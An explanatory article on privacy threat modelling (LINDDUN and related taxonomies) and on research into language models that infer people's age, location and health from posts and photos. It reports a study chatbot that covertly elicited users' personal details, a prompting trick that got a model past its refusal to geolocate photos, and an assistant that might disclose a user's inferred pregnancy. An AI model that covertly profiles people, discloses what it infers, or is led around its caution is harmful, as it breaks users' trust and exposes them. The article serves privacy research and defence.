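# Privacy threat taxonomies and AI systems that infer, combine and disclose personal information

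## What privacy threat taxonomies are and what they assume about software

A privacy threat taxonomy is a fixed list of the kinds of privacy harm or weakness an analyst checks a system for. Engineers use them early in a project, because a design that gathers too much about people is hard to fix once the software is running. The best-known list is LINDDUN, a privacy threat modelling method from KU Leuven in Belgium. Its name is an acronym of seven threat types, which include linking scattered data about a person, identifying someone who expected to stay anonymous, and failing to comply with data protection rules.

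Researchers at KU Leuven published LINDDUN in 2011, and the software they had in mind mostly stored and forwarded records. Assistants that run on language models also derive facts nobody recorded, combine material from different conversations, and choose what to write to whom. Some privacy engineers think the existing categories already cover these behaviors, while others would refine, add to or replace the categories. Much of the disagreement is about what the categories mean and what kind of software they were designed for.

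### Drawing a system and checking it

Threat modelling began in security engineering. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), written for people who draft web standards, describes it as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence. Many practitioners organise the work around four questions from the security engineer Adam Shostack: what are we working on, what could go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? *Appendix C* of a guide to genomic data from NIST, the US standards institute, uses the same questions for privacy. A taxonomy helps practitioners answer the second question, what could go wrong.

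Before that, the analyst needs a data flow diagram, which shows the system as outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. On a website where patients book appointments, the patient is an outside party, the booking program is a process and the appointment table is a store. Arrows show names and times moving from one to the next. At each element, the analyst asks which threat types could apply. For example, someone might be able to tell that two bookings belong to the same patient, or a stranger might be able to find out that a patient has a booking at all. Where a type seems to apply, the analyst turns to its threat tree, which breaks the type down into threat characteristics. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Bellemans, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains that lower nodes in the tree describe more specifically how the threat arises and what causes it.

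NIST's *Question 2* works through the example of a laboratory pipeline for sequencing genomes. The analysts split the core of the pipeline into nine segments, each with a source, a flow and a destination. In one segment, a receiving clerk hands a biological sample to a lab technician. The analysts dismiss six of the seven LINDDUN threat types here, for reasons such as the donor's informed consent and the need to keep the sample identifiable at this stage. The remaining type is linking. If people know that the technician works on a particular disease, the sample's destination alone could tie it to that disease. NIST classifies this under a characteristic called profiling an individual.

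Without a list of threats, the result of an analysis depends heavily on who does it. *Knowledge is Power*, by Wuyts, Sion and colleagues, gives this as the reason for putting expertise into a reusable catalogue. In *Privacy Threats in Software Architectures*, Wuyts (2015) ran two studies of people using LINDDUN, with 8 participants analysing a system's requirements in one and 54 analysing its architecture in the other. The method guided them well, but they did not discover threats that were missing from the catalogue. Even wording choices that look like a matter of taste can therefore determine which threats an analyst finds.

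### How LINDDUN defines its seven types

LINDDUN was modelled on STRIDE, a Microsoft security method whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Privacy had no equally mature method, so Mina Deng, Kim Wuyts and colleagues set out to provide one in *A privacy threat analysis framework* (2011). Wuyts developed and tested LINDDUN further in her doctoral thesis.

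LINDDUN has six steps. The analyst draws a data flow diagram, maps each element to the threat types that could affect it, and uses threat trees to decide which of these threats are real. The analyst then ranks the threats by risk, turns them into privacy requirements, and picks technologies that meet those requirements. LINDDUN does not prescribe a ranking method.

Each threat type negates a privacy property. Most of the properties come from a terminology by Andreas Pfitzmann and Marit Hansen, which uses the term "item of interest" for anything an attacker might want to relate to something else, such as a person, a message, an action or a record. Unlinkability, for example, means that an attacker cannot sufficiently distinguish whether two items in the system are related, and the analyst decides what counts as sufficient. Linkability is the threat that an attacker can make this distinction.

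The wording of the threat types has changed since 2011. *Robust and reusable LINDDUN privacy threat knowledge* (Sion, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2025) revises the catalogue, and *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) gives a current definition of each type while extending the method to generative AI. The table compares those definitions with the 2011 meanings, which follow Wuyts's restatement of the properties.

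| Type now (name in 2011) | Meaning in 2011 | Present wording, from Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linking (linkability) | An attacker can sufficiently distinguish whether two or more items of interest are related | "Associating data items or user actions to learn more about an individual or group" |
| Identifying (identifiability) | An attacker can sufficiently identify the subject within a set of possible subjects | "Learning the identity of an individual, through leaks, deduction, or inference" |
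| Non-repudiation (same) | An attacker can prove that a user knows, has done or has said something | "Being able to attribute a claim to an individual" |
| Detecting (detectability) | An attacker can sufficiently distinguish whether an item of interest exists | "Deducing the involvement of an individual through observation" |
| Data disclosure (disclosure of information) | The content of data reaches someone who has no authority to see it | "Excessively collecting, storing, processing or sharing personal data" |
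| Unawareness and unintervenability (content unawareness) | A user does not understand the consequences of sharing personal information | "Insufficiently informing, involving or empowering individuals" when handling data about them |
| Non-compliance (policy and consent non-compliance) | The system does not carry out its own privacy policy or the consent the user gave | "Deviating from security and data management best practices, standards and legislation" |

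In security, non-repudiation is usually a good thing because it provides a firm record of who did what, such as proof that an online shop's customer signed for a parcel. For a voter or a whistleblower, such proof is a privacy threat. *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks*, an Open University teaching page, gives the example of a woman who searches for abortion clinics where abortion is illegal, and whose search history could be used in a prosecution. To illustrate detecting, the same page describes a login form that displays "welcome back!" when someone enters a known email address. Anyone who enters the address learns that its owner has an account, without reading any records.

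In 2011, the definition of unawareness placed much of the responsibility on users, who were supposed to avoid giving away too much and to keep their data up to date. By 2015, Wuyts had shifted that responsibility towards the system, and the current definition covers what the system fails to tell people or let them do. Data disclosure once meant a leak but now covers much more. A company with perfectly secure servers poses a disclosure threat if it tracks its users' location all day for no good reason.

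LINDDUN's changes to linking and identifying matter most for software that infers. In 2011, linkability meant only whether two items belonged together. The definition of linking now includes a purpose, "to learn more about an individual or group", which covers whatever the combined items reveal. The definition of identifying now explicitly includes deduction and inference, but only of who someone is. Four of the 2011 definitions mention an attacker, while none of the seven current ones do. NIST likewise says that the threat to privacy is sometimes the system itself, operating as designed. The criticism that LINDDUN deals only with stolen records and matched identifiers may therefore apply to the 2011 text but not the current one.

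LINDDUN has no single current text. NIST paraphrases data disclosure as an avoidable transfer of a person's data across a boundary. By that definition, a program that infers something private but doesn't pass it on has disclosed nothing, though under KU Leuven's wording it may have processed personal data excessively. MDN's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools*, a reference page for web developers, defines linking as the ability to associate data or actions with an individual or group, but doesn't mention learning more about them. Two teams that read different summaries of LINDDUN could therefore disagree about whether to list an inference as a threat.

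LINDDUN also divides the types into hard and soft privacy. Hard privacy means that people hand over as little data as possible, so that they need not trust whoever receives it. Soft privacy assumes that they have already lost control of their data and must rely on the honesty and competence of the organisation that holds it. Bellemans and colleagues count the first five types in the table as hard and the last two as soft. The categories overlap a little, because access control, which Wuyts names among the main means of soft privacy, is also an obvious defence against disclosure, a hard type.

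### Solove's legal taxonomy

The main counterpart on the legal side is Daniel Solove's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), which sorts sixteen kinds of harmful activity into four groups: collecting information, processing it, spreading it, and invading people's lives. These include aggregation, which is combining data about a person, and identification, which is connecting data to a particular individual. Secondary use is using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Exclusion is leaving people unaware of what data others hold about them. Decisional interference is intrusion into a person's private decisions, which Solove associated mainly with governments.

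Solove's aggregation and identification closely resemble LINDDUN's linking and identifying, and his exclusion overlaps with its unawareness. LINDDUN has no separate type for secondary use, so an analyst would have to file it under non-compliance or, on the current wording, excessive processing. The 2011 list had no equivalent of decisional interference. However, Solove's taxonomy names harms but, as Liao and colleagues point out, has no procedure for examining a particular system, so it doesn't show an engineer with a diagram where to look for them.

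### An assistant with a memory

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to generate new text. An agent is a language model that plans and acts through tools, which are outside functions it can call, such as a mail account, a calendar or a web search. Many agents also have a memory, which stores notes from earlier sessions for the model to consult later. Liao and colleagues analysed an assistant of this kind that runs on a phone or laptop and can book travel, order food and compose messages.

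Suppose Ana uses such an assistant, which has a memory and access to her mail, calendar and shopping account. Over several weeks, she asks it about remedies for nausea and has it move a meeting so she can visit a clinic. When it orders dinner for her, she swaps the wine for juice. Then she asks it to write to her manager to postpone a work trip.

The system contains no statement that Ana is pregnant. Someone who had watched all of this might well guess that she is, but could be wrong, because a stomach complaint and a course of medication would explain the same events. Bellemans and colleagues list detailed profiles like this, built from seemingly harmless inputs, among the new risks that generative AI brings.

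Hard privacy, which advises people to hand over as little data as possible, also doesn't suit Ana's situation. The assistant is useless without her mail and calendar, so she has already given it both. Her protection now depends mostly on what the software and the company behind it do with that data.

### Three assumptions about software

LINDDUN's original method can be read as making three assumptions: that anything that can leak is already an item in the system, that threats occur at elements of the diagram, and that a process does what the diagram shows. These assumptions are inferred, and the 2011 definitions support some better than others.

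The definitions seem at first to treat anything that can leak as an item already in the system. Linkability concerns a relation between items, detectability concerns whether an item exists, and disclosure concerns an item's content. Ana's pregnancy does not appear in the content of any message, calendar entry or order.

But Pfitzmann and Hansen also describe anonymity with respect to an attribute, as the unlinkability of a person and that attribute, and Wuyts repeats the description. An analyst could write down "is pregnant" as an attribute and ask whether an observer could link Ana to it. This stretches the idea, since the stock examples of an attribute are sending and receiving a message, but the definition does not require the attribute to be on file anywhere. In practice, though, the diagram shows mail, a calendar and a shop, so somebody has to think of pregnancy, or of health in general,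 before checking for it. Wuyts's participants found nothing outside the catalogue, so it seems optimistic to expect that an analyst would.

Some other taxonomies list derivation by name. PANOPTIC, from the US research organisation MITRE, has entries for deriving information about individuals and for deriving sensitive information, which it defines as extracting novel facts by analysis. NIST applied both PANOPTIC and LINDDUN to the sequencing pipeline and matched PANOPTIC's attacks to LINDDUN's threats. It matched one set of attacks, in which an insider infers a donor's health from the studies that use the sample, to linking. But it matched an attack that PANOPTIC describes as deriving sensitive information to a data disclosure threat about corrupted software from outside suppliers. The second match is loose, which suggests that even careful analysts using the newer definitions have no settled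 category for derived facts.

The claim that threats sit at elements of the diagram has much firmer support. In the original method, each threat tree covers one threat type at one kind of element: an outside party, a flow, a store or a process. A later variant examines whole interactions, as NIST did with its nine segments. This gives the analyst more context for each decision, but it can still split one threat across several segments. In NIST's results, five of the nine segments have the same linking characteristic, because samples or data that move together at about the time of a known study could be tied to the disease under study. That link depends on timing across the whole pipeline and some outside knowledge, but the method records it five times. NIST observes that real privacy attacks do not usually happen at the level of a single flow, and it added PANOPTIC partly for that reason.

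Ana's clues are spread out in the same way. The nausea question travels on one flow, the calendar change on another and the dinner order on a third, so an analyst who checks each flow separately could reasonably pass all three. If the assistant's memory keeps everything, the analyst can catch the combination by checking that data store for linking, as LINDDUN prescribes. But if the assistant rereads the mail and calendar for each task and combines the clues while it works, no store ever holds the combination. The analyst would then have to catch it at the process, by considering together all the data the process can reach. LINDDUN permits this, since processes are elements too, but an analyst who starts from the individual flows can easily miss it.

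The remaining question is whether the process itself does what the diagram shows. The 2011 text allows for the possibility that it doesn't. It includes policy and consent non-compliance as a threat because a system may behave differently from what was promised, and Wuyts concedes that few technical measures can guarantee compliance. As fallbacks, she mentions penalties in employees' contracts and an auditor who checks that the policy is followed. The method also includes documenting assumptions, so analysts can record that a component may misbehave.

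Those remedies, though, are meant for cases where an organisation's staff or code break a rule that someone could state in advance. Liao and colleagues point out that a language model's reply to a given prompt varies and depends largely on the model, which makes the output hard to predict. The system may therefore misinterpret the context and share one person's sensitive data with another, even if no one has broken a policy.

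The last step in Ana's diagram is an arrow from the assistant to her manager, labeled something like "message about trip". If the program filled in a template, the analyst could read the template and know what the manager would learn. With a language model, the same arrow could stand for a message that says only that Ana needs to move the trip, one that mentions the clinic visit as a helpful reason, or one that suggests she would rather not fly for the next few months. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether it is proper for a manager to know any of this depends on the norms of the setting the information came from.

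## Inference: deriving a personal fact that nobody recorded

Guessing from Ana's messages and orders that she is pregnant would be attribute inference, which means deriving a personal fact, such as location or health, from material that does not state it. Most experiments on it use public posts instead of private mail, because posts are easier to collect. A language model reads what someone wrote and answers questions about the writer, and the procedure would be much the same for an assistant like Ana's.

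### Definition and scoring

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, set the problem out formally. Take a person u who has written some texts t. The attacker picks a set of target attributes A, such as age, city and income, and each attribute a has a true value yᵤ(a). A template wraps the texts in instructions to make a prompt:

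P(t) = opening instructions + t + closing instructions

The model reads the prompt and returns a guess ŷᵤ(a) for every attribute. The attacker can swap the model or reword the instructions, and wants as many correct guesses per person as possible. Over everyone in a test, the usual score is

accuracy = (1/N) Σᵤ Σₐ 1[ŷᵤ(a) = yᵤ(a)]

The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of person-attribute pairs for which the tester has an answer. Top-1 accuracy counts only matches on the model's first guess, while top-3 accuracy counts a match in any of its first three. A refusal and a confident wrong answer both score zero. The score does not measure whether a correct guess wrongs anyone.

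### Attacks on training data

Attribute inference is easy to confuse with attacks on a model's training data, which have received more attention. *Position* (2025), which surveys 1,322 papers on AI and privacy, argues that researchers have focused too much on memorisation and too little on threats such as inference.

Memorisation makes data extraction possible. If a model prints someone's phone number because the number was in its training text, it has repeated the number rather than inferred it. *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (Smith, Shamsabadi et al., 2023) defines extraction as reconstructing training text word for word. Membership inference aims only to find out whether a particular text was in the training data. That can also be sensitive, since anyone whose notes helped train a hospital's model was presumably a patient there.

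An older attack on training records is also called attribute inference. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, describe an attacker who has part of a record from a model's training data, such as a patient's age and diagnosis, and wants to fill in a missing field, such as ethnicity. The attacker feeds the model each possible value and looks at how its output changes. Jayaraman and Evans compared this with plain imputation, which fills in the likeliest value given the other fields, without using the model. Earlier attacks did no better than imputation. A new attack that examined the model's individual neurons did better when the attacker knew little about the population. When the attacker had only 50 outside records to learn from, half of the attack's hundred most confident predictions of Hispanic ethnicity were right, compared with about a quarter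 for imputation.

*A Survey on Responsible LLMs* (2025) uses "attribute inference" for deductions from training texts, prompts or outside texts, so readers have to check which source a given paper means. The source matters for protection because removing Ana's data from a training set would prevent a model from memorising it, but would not stop a model from inferring facts about her from mail it reads today. On a data flow diagram, extraction and membership inference concern a store of training data, whereas the attribute inference discussed in this section happens at the process, using whatever text reaches it.

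Jayaraman and Evans's comparison is also useful for checking the newer attack, because a model can be right about a writer either from something in the post or merely because the answer is right for most similar people.

### From cues to a guess

Suppose someone posts this on a forum in October 2026:

> Metro's off again so I'll be late getting the bairn from the other side of the river. Same line made me late for my first day at big school in September 2007.

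A model first has to pick out the informative details. Being late could describe a commuter anywhere, but "bairn", "Metro", the river, "big school" and the date all narrow the possibilities.

Using these details takes knowledge of the world. "Bairn" means a child in Scotland and north-east England. Several cities have a Metro, among them Newcastle, Paris and Washington. English children start secondary school at eleven, in September, while Scottish schools go back in August. The post states none of these facts, and a reader who had never come across "bairn" would learn nothing from the word, however carefully they reasoned.

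The model has to combine these facts to work out where the writer lives, because no single one is enough. People say "bairn" all over Scotland, and "Metro" could refer to large cities on several continents. Little besides Tyneside fits both words, since its Metro crosses the river between Newcastle and Gateshead, and the September start also makes Scotland less likely. To work out the writer's age, the model needs the date of the post as well as the date in it. Someone who started secondary school at eleven in September 2007 is thirty or thirty-one in October 2026.

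Some of these conclusions are more certain than others. Tyneside and "about thirty" are good guesses. It's less certain that the writer is a parent, since the bairn could be a nephew, and the writer mentions where they went to school but not where they were born.

A model can sometimes infer a personal fact from a single comment by using general knowledge. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn". OpenAI's language model GPT-4 placed the commuter in Melbourne because drivers there use that manoeuvre.

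Models often give reasons for a guess, but a plausible explanation may not describe how the model reached it. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the posts a model cites contain the information it needs. A model was given only the cited posts from real Reddit histories, about 3% of what a typical user had written. It recovered the person's age or sex in 51.9% of cases, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. This suggests that a few revealing posts often contain much of the information, though the full history gave a better result.

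### The founding study

Staab and colleagues ran the first broad study of attribute inference with general-purpose language models. They sampled 520 profiles from Reddit, a discussion site where most people use pseudonyms, with 5,814 comments posted between 2012 and early 2016. They themselves labelled the profiles for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They rated each label for certainty and for how hard it was to infer, and kept the 1,066 they were at least "quite certain" of. They then gave the comments to nine models, each of which produced three ranked guesses per attribute.

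GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% top-1 accuracy and 95.2% top-3 accuracy. Larger models did better, with Meta's Llama 2 scoring 51% in its smallest version and 66% in its largest. The annotation took people about 112 hours, and Staab and colleagues estimate that a model does the same work 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost. Unlike the models, the annotators could use search engines and see which forum a comment came from. They needed the forum's name for 51 labels, as when a comment came from a forum about Houston, but GPT-4 got many of these labels from the comments alone.

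However, the 85.5% measures agreement with the annotators, and nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were true. If a model and an annotator both assumed that a certain kind of post came from a man, their shared prejudice would raise the score. Later work with better labels makes it unlikely that shared prejudice explains much of the result, at least for age and sex. Khan and colleagues used labels that Reddit users had attached to their own accounts, and removed comments that stated the answer directly. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, still scored 94.8% with a single prompt on the users whom every system in the comparison could process.

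The top-3 figure deserves less weight because, when an attribute has only a few possible values, three guesses cover most or all of them. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) gives this warning about its own results on 240 synthetic conversations, where the first guess was right 76.5% of the time and the top three guesses included the right answer 94.3% of the time.

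Staab and colleagues also tested a chatbot that asks for the cues instead of waiting for them. It was instructed to chat pleasantly while secretly working out the user's home, age and sex. The users were simulated and instructed not to reveal any of this, yet the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time. How well this would work on real people is unknown, since an experiment on them would have been hard to justify.

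### Newer models on text

The 520 profiles were too personal to publish, so much later work uses SynthPAI, a dataset of 7,823 comments by 300 invented people. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) reports that human readers could not tell these comments from real ones.

In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used it to compare a single prompt with AutoProfiler, a system of four cooperating agents. One plans, one fetches posts, one extracts personal details, and one resolves contradictions. The table shows their results with GPT-5, a successor to GPT-4, beside the original ones. The results in the first column come from different texts, so they can't be fairly compared with the others.

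| Attribute | GPT-4 on real profiles (Staab and colleagues) | GPT-5 on SynthPAI, one prompt (Du and colleagues) | GPT-5 on SynthPAI, four agents (Du and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 89.4% | 94.8% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| Location | 86.2% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Age | 78.3% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
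| Education | 67.8% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Income | 62.5% | 68.4% | 78.9% |

Du and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on SynthPAI with the same single prompt, and the newer model gained less than five points on every attribute. The agents seem to add far more, but that result is uncertain. When Khan and colleagues reran both methods with GPT-4o, AutoProfiler scored 88.3% and the single prompt scored 88.7%. Scoring may explain part of the discrepancy, because Khan and colleagues accept looser matches, such as an age range that contains the right age. On long, real Reddit histories, AutoProfiler failed to finish for 64 of 208 users.

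Du and colleagues estimate that AutoProfiler can profile someone in about 30 seconds for 59 cents, while a person would need roughly an hour. More capable models have come out since all these tests, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

### Locating photographs

A photo can reveal where it was taken even after the coordinates are removed from its file. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, took 500 photos in California, many of them around private homes, and asked 13 models where each photo was taken. California law counts location data as precise if it places a person within 1,850 feet (about 564 metres). GPT-5 located 17.4% of the photos to within that distance, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro located 19.7%. The 268 people who tried the same task had little experience of it and located 6.0%, even though they could search the web.

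Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, widened the test to 525 outdoor photos from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything else that directly gave away the location. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper and newer Google model, placed 25.7% of them within one kilometre and 58.5% within 25 kilometres, for about 17 cents a photo. Its median error was 9 kilometres, but its mean error was 521 kilometres because a minority of guesses were very far off. Someone who relied on a single answer would usually get roughly the right area but occasionally the wrong country.

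How accurately a model can infer where a photo was taken depends heavily on the type of picture. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) found that 25 models did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on images resembling social media posts.

Models combine visual clues much as they combine words. In one example from Shi and colleagues, a photo shows three chain stores, a red kerb and flats above the shops. Each chain has many branches, but the model reasoned that all three were together in one district of Austin, Texas. Gemini's reasoning mentioned signs for 69% of the photos it placed within a kilometre of the correct location. When it placed photos less precisely, it relied mostly on the type of surroundings, plants and climate.

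### What reasoning and search add

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5-mini placed 7.6% of the photos within a kilometre when simply asked for a location, and 11% when it could also search the web. The figure rose to 17% when the model was also instructed to list the clues and then narrow down from country to street. Accuracy at the continent level changed little, staying between 83% and 87% in all three set-ups. *GEO-Detective* (2025), which describes an agent with similar tools, likewise reports the greatest added risk on difficult images.

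Prompting a model to reason can also get it to answer when it otherwise would not. In Luo and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gave a usable address for only 13% of the photos. When they told it to work through the visual clues first, it answered for 74% of the photos it had left unanswered, and was within 564 metres on about 12% of them. A low score on a privacy test can therefore reflect easily bypassed caution more than a lack of ability.

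More reasoning does not always improve accuracy, though. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) used models to predict individuals' survey answers and found that turning on a reasoning mode changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found similar results for general factual questions. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini barely changed when it produced over eight times as much reasoning, and for most models longer reasoning did not reduce the rate of made-up answers.

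These findings are consistent if reasoning helps mainly when the clues are present but hard to combine. A model that doesn't know what "bairn" means won't find out by thinking for longer, but it could look the word up. Staab and colleagues saw a related pattern before reasoning models existed. GPT-4 did better on labels for which annotators had needed to look something up than on labels that had needed more reasoning but no search. An assistant with web access, like many current agents, can look up missing facts as well as reason about the clues it has.

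### How the guesses go wrong

The best evidence on errors comes from *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026), in which people judged inferences about themselves. The 465 participants installed an app that sent their contacts, calendar, current location and ten photos to two Llama models. The system then chose five inferences per person that it rated likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. Participants judged 48.8% of these accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate and about 31% wrong to some degree.

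A few of the facts the system got right were hardly inferences. One was a car insurance policy with its number, which the model had evidently just read. So the share of facts that the system derived correctly may be lower than 48.8%.

About a third of the errors that participants described were wrong assumptions about income. Typically, the model inferred that someone was well off because they lived in a well-off neighbourhood. Another 12% attached a true fact to the wrong person, as when photos of a woman's daughter beside a horse led a model to infer that the mother rode horses. Some of the models' reasoning was stereotyping. In one case, a model used a neighbourhood's reputation for diversity as evidence that the user might be involved in the LGBTQ+ community. This is another example of imputation, since the inference is based on the area and may not be true of the person.

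Radway and colleagues expect commercial systems to do better than theirs, which used older open models and about three minutes of computing per person. Stronger models do seem likely to misread fewer abbreviations and confuse fewer dates. They seem less likely to improve estimates of income, because if a phone contains nothing about someone's pay, the model can only estimate it from their neighbourhood.

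A model's own confidence is a weak safeguard. AutoProfiler rated its confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 98% of its inferences about Reddit users, and two researchers who checked a sample agreed with every inference that had those scores. But they had only the posts to check against, so they could have missed errors that the users themselves would have recognized. A participant in Radway and colleagues' study, for example, knew that the horse was her daughter's.

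Both the models and the tests handle rare characteristics poorly. In one set of census data that Jayaraman and Evans used, a program that always names the most common race is right 78% of the time and wrong about everybody else. A high average accuracy can therefore hide total failure on small groups. The standard benchmarks also mostly cover demographic facts such as age and occupation. Ana's pregnancy is closer to the reproductive health inferences in Radway and colleagues' study, but those made up only about 0.3% of the total, or half a dozen cases. So 85% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an assistant would guess correctly about her.

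### Why masking names and numbers falls short

The traditional way to anonymise text is to cover up names, places, dates and numbers. In the invented post, this would remove "September 2007" and perhaps "Metro". The references to the bairn, the river and the big school would remain, and they would still give a reader a fair idea of where the writer lives.

Staab and colleagues masked the text with a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure service, set to remove every location, date, age, organisation and number that it detected. GPT-4 could still infer location with about 55% accuracy, down from about 86%. Masking worked best where people had stated the fact outright. Across five attributes, accuracy dropped from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest labels and from 78.2% to 59.2% on labels that took some inference.

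For the hardest labels, accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 61.5% after masking. This is weak evidence that masking is useless against subtle cues, because there were so few of these labels that the percentages must mean nine right answers out of thirteen before masking and eight after. The comparison among easier labels supports the same conclusion much better.

### Rewriting the cues

A language model that can find revealing cues can also help remove them. In adversarial anonymisation, one model acts as the attacker, guessing the writer's attributes and explaining which words revealed them. Another model rewrites those words, and the two repeat the process. The invented post might keep its complaint but lose the clues to the writer's city and age: "Train's off again so I'll be late picking up my kid. It made me late for school once, too."

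*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences on two sets of Reddit-style texts and proposes a new one, IntentAnony. It tries to work out what the writer wants to say and keeps the clues needed to say it, such as the approximate age of a thirty-year-old asking for career advice. The table shows how many attributes a model could still guess after each defence was applied, and how useful the text remained, with the original scoring 1.

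| Defence, as tested by Shen and colleagues | Correct guesses, first dataset | Correct guesses, SynthPAI | Usefulness, first dataset | Usefulness, SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 61% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Masking with Azure | 41% | 50% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Paraphrasing | 61% | 58% | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 37% | 33% | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| IntentAnony | 35% | 41% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

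Ordinary paraphrasing did badly at both protecting privacy and preserving usefulness, because it changes the wording but leaves the clues. Adversarial anonymisation protected people better than masking but apparently made the texts less useful. However, two thirds of the usefulness score depends on how much of the original wording survives, which penalises any method that rewrites. On the first dataset, adversarially anonymised texts kept slightly more of the meaning than masked ones and were far more readable (almost 1 against 0.37 on the readability score).

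The averages also hide large differences between attributes. On the first dataset, adversarial anonymisation cut the share of correct guesses from 59% to 16% for location, but only from 74% to 68% for income. Yan and colleagues point out that an attacker can still extract an answer from anonymised text when an attribute has few possible values, as with sex or income band.

Their alternative is to make the attacker's model refuse. They add a short string of text to a post, chosen by trial and error so that the model responds to a profiling prompt with something like "I cannot answer that". Together with rewriting, this cut the attacker's accuracy on open models from around 50% to below 5%. But to find the string, the defender needs access to a model's internal probabilities, which companies often don't provide. An attacker who noticed the odd text at the end of every post could also delete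 it.

Planting false clues in a photograph hides its location better than removing real ones. In tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5-mini placed 17.0% of unedited photos within a kilometre of where they were taken. Erasing revealing details reduced that share to 10.9%. Their tool, GeoShift, picks a similar-looking place elsewhere and edits small details, such as signs, to point there. It reduced the share to 2.5%, for about six cents a photo. The edited pictures look much like the originals, but the deliberate falsehoods would be a problem for anyone who wanted to use them as a record. The best-performing version of GeoShift also sends the original photo to a commercial model.

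All of these defences work on material that someone is about to publish. Ana can't use them against her own assistant, because it needs the real time of her clinic visit to move the meeting.

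## When an inference about a person is a privacy violation

Experiments on attribute inference measure how often a model guesses correctly, but a correct guess doesn't necessarily violate anyone's privacy. A doctor who hears a stranger coughing on a train may suspect bronchitis without violating the stranger's privacy. Some leading researchers on data privacy go further and argue that applying general knowledge to a person is never a privacy violation. Their argument began with the question of how much readers should be able to learn about any one person from a published table of averages.

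### An ideal that useful data cannot meet

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the demanding standard that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it.

Cynthia Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can guarantee that access to it will reveal nothing about a person that couldn't be learned without it. In her example, Terry Gross's exact height is a secret. An attacker knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, but doesn't know that average. If a database publishes women's average heights by nationality, the attacker can work out Gross's height, whether or not she is in the database.

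The general proof replaces the remark about Lithuanian women with a hint from a helper who has seen all the data. Call the secret y and the useful answers that the database provides w. The answers must be hard to predict, since otherwise nobody would need the database. The helper picks a random seed s and uses it to turn w into a random-looking string r, which is as long as the secret. The hint is

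z = (s, y ⊕ r)

The symbol ⊕ stands for a way of combining two strings of bits so that anyone who has r can recover the secret, y. The hint looks like noise without the database, but an attacker with access to the database can learn w, rebuild r from w and s, and recover y. Adding small errors to the answers does not prevent this, because another version of the procedure still works whenever the answers are accurate enough to be useful.

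Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, concede that their attacker is "arguably contrived", and few real attackers have such a helper. They still conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Encryption can protect a message from an eavesdropper who lacks the intended reader's key, but a published statistic has no such key, and the attacker may be one of its intended readers.

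### Differential privacy and the smoker

Dwork's alternative was to limit how much difference any one person's record can make. Let K be a program that takes a dataset and returns an answer with some randomness in it. K is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one person's record, and for any set S of possible answers,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

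The number ε (epsilon) limits how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of any given result. If ε is 0.1, the result becomes at most about 11% more likely. If ε is 1, it can become up to 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its smokers have lung cancer. One patient changes the true count by at most one, so adding random noise with a typical size of 1/ε, or about ten patients when ε is 0.1, is enough to hide whether any particular patient is in the records. The noise does little to hide a strong link between smoking and cancer among thousands of people.

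The guarantee does not rule out harm. "A bad disclosure can still occur", Dwork writes, but the presence of the person's own data will not cause it. An insurer might read the hospital's figures and charge every smoker more, including those who have never been patients there. Any one patient who had stayed out of the records would almost certainly have faced the same increase.

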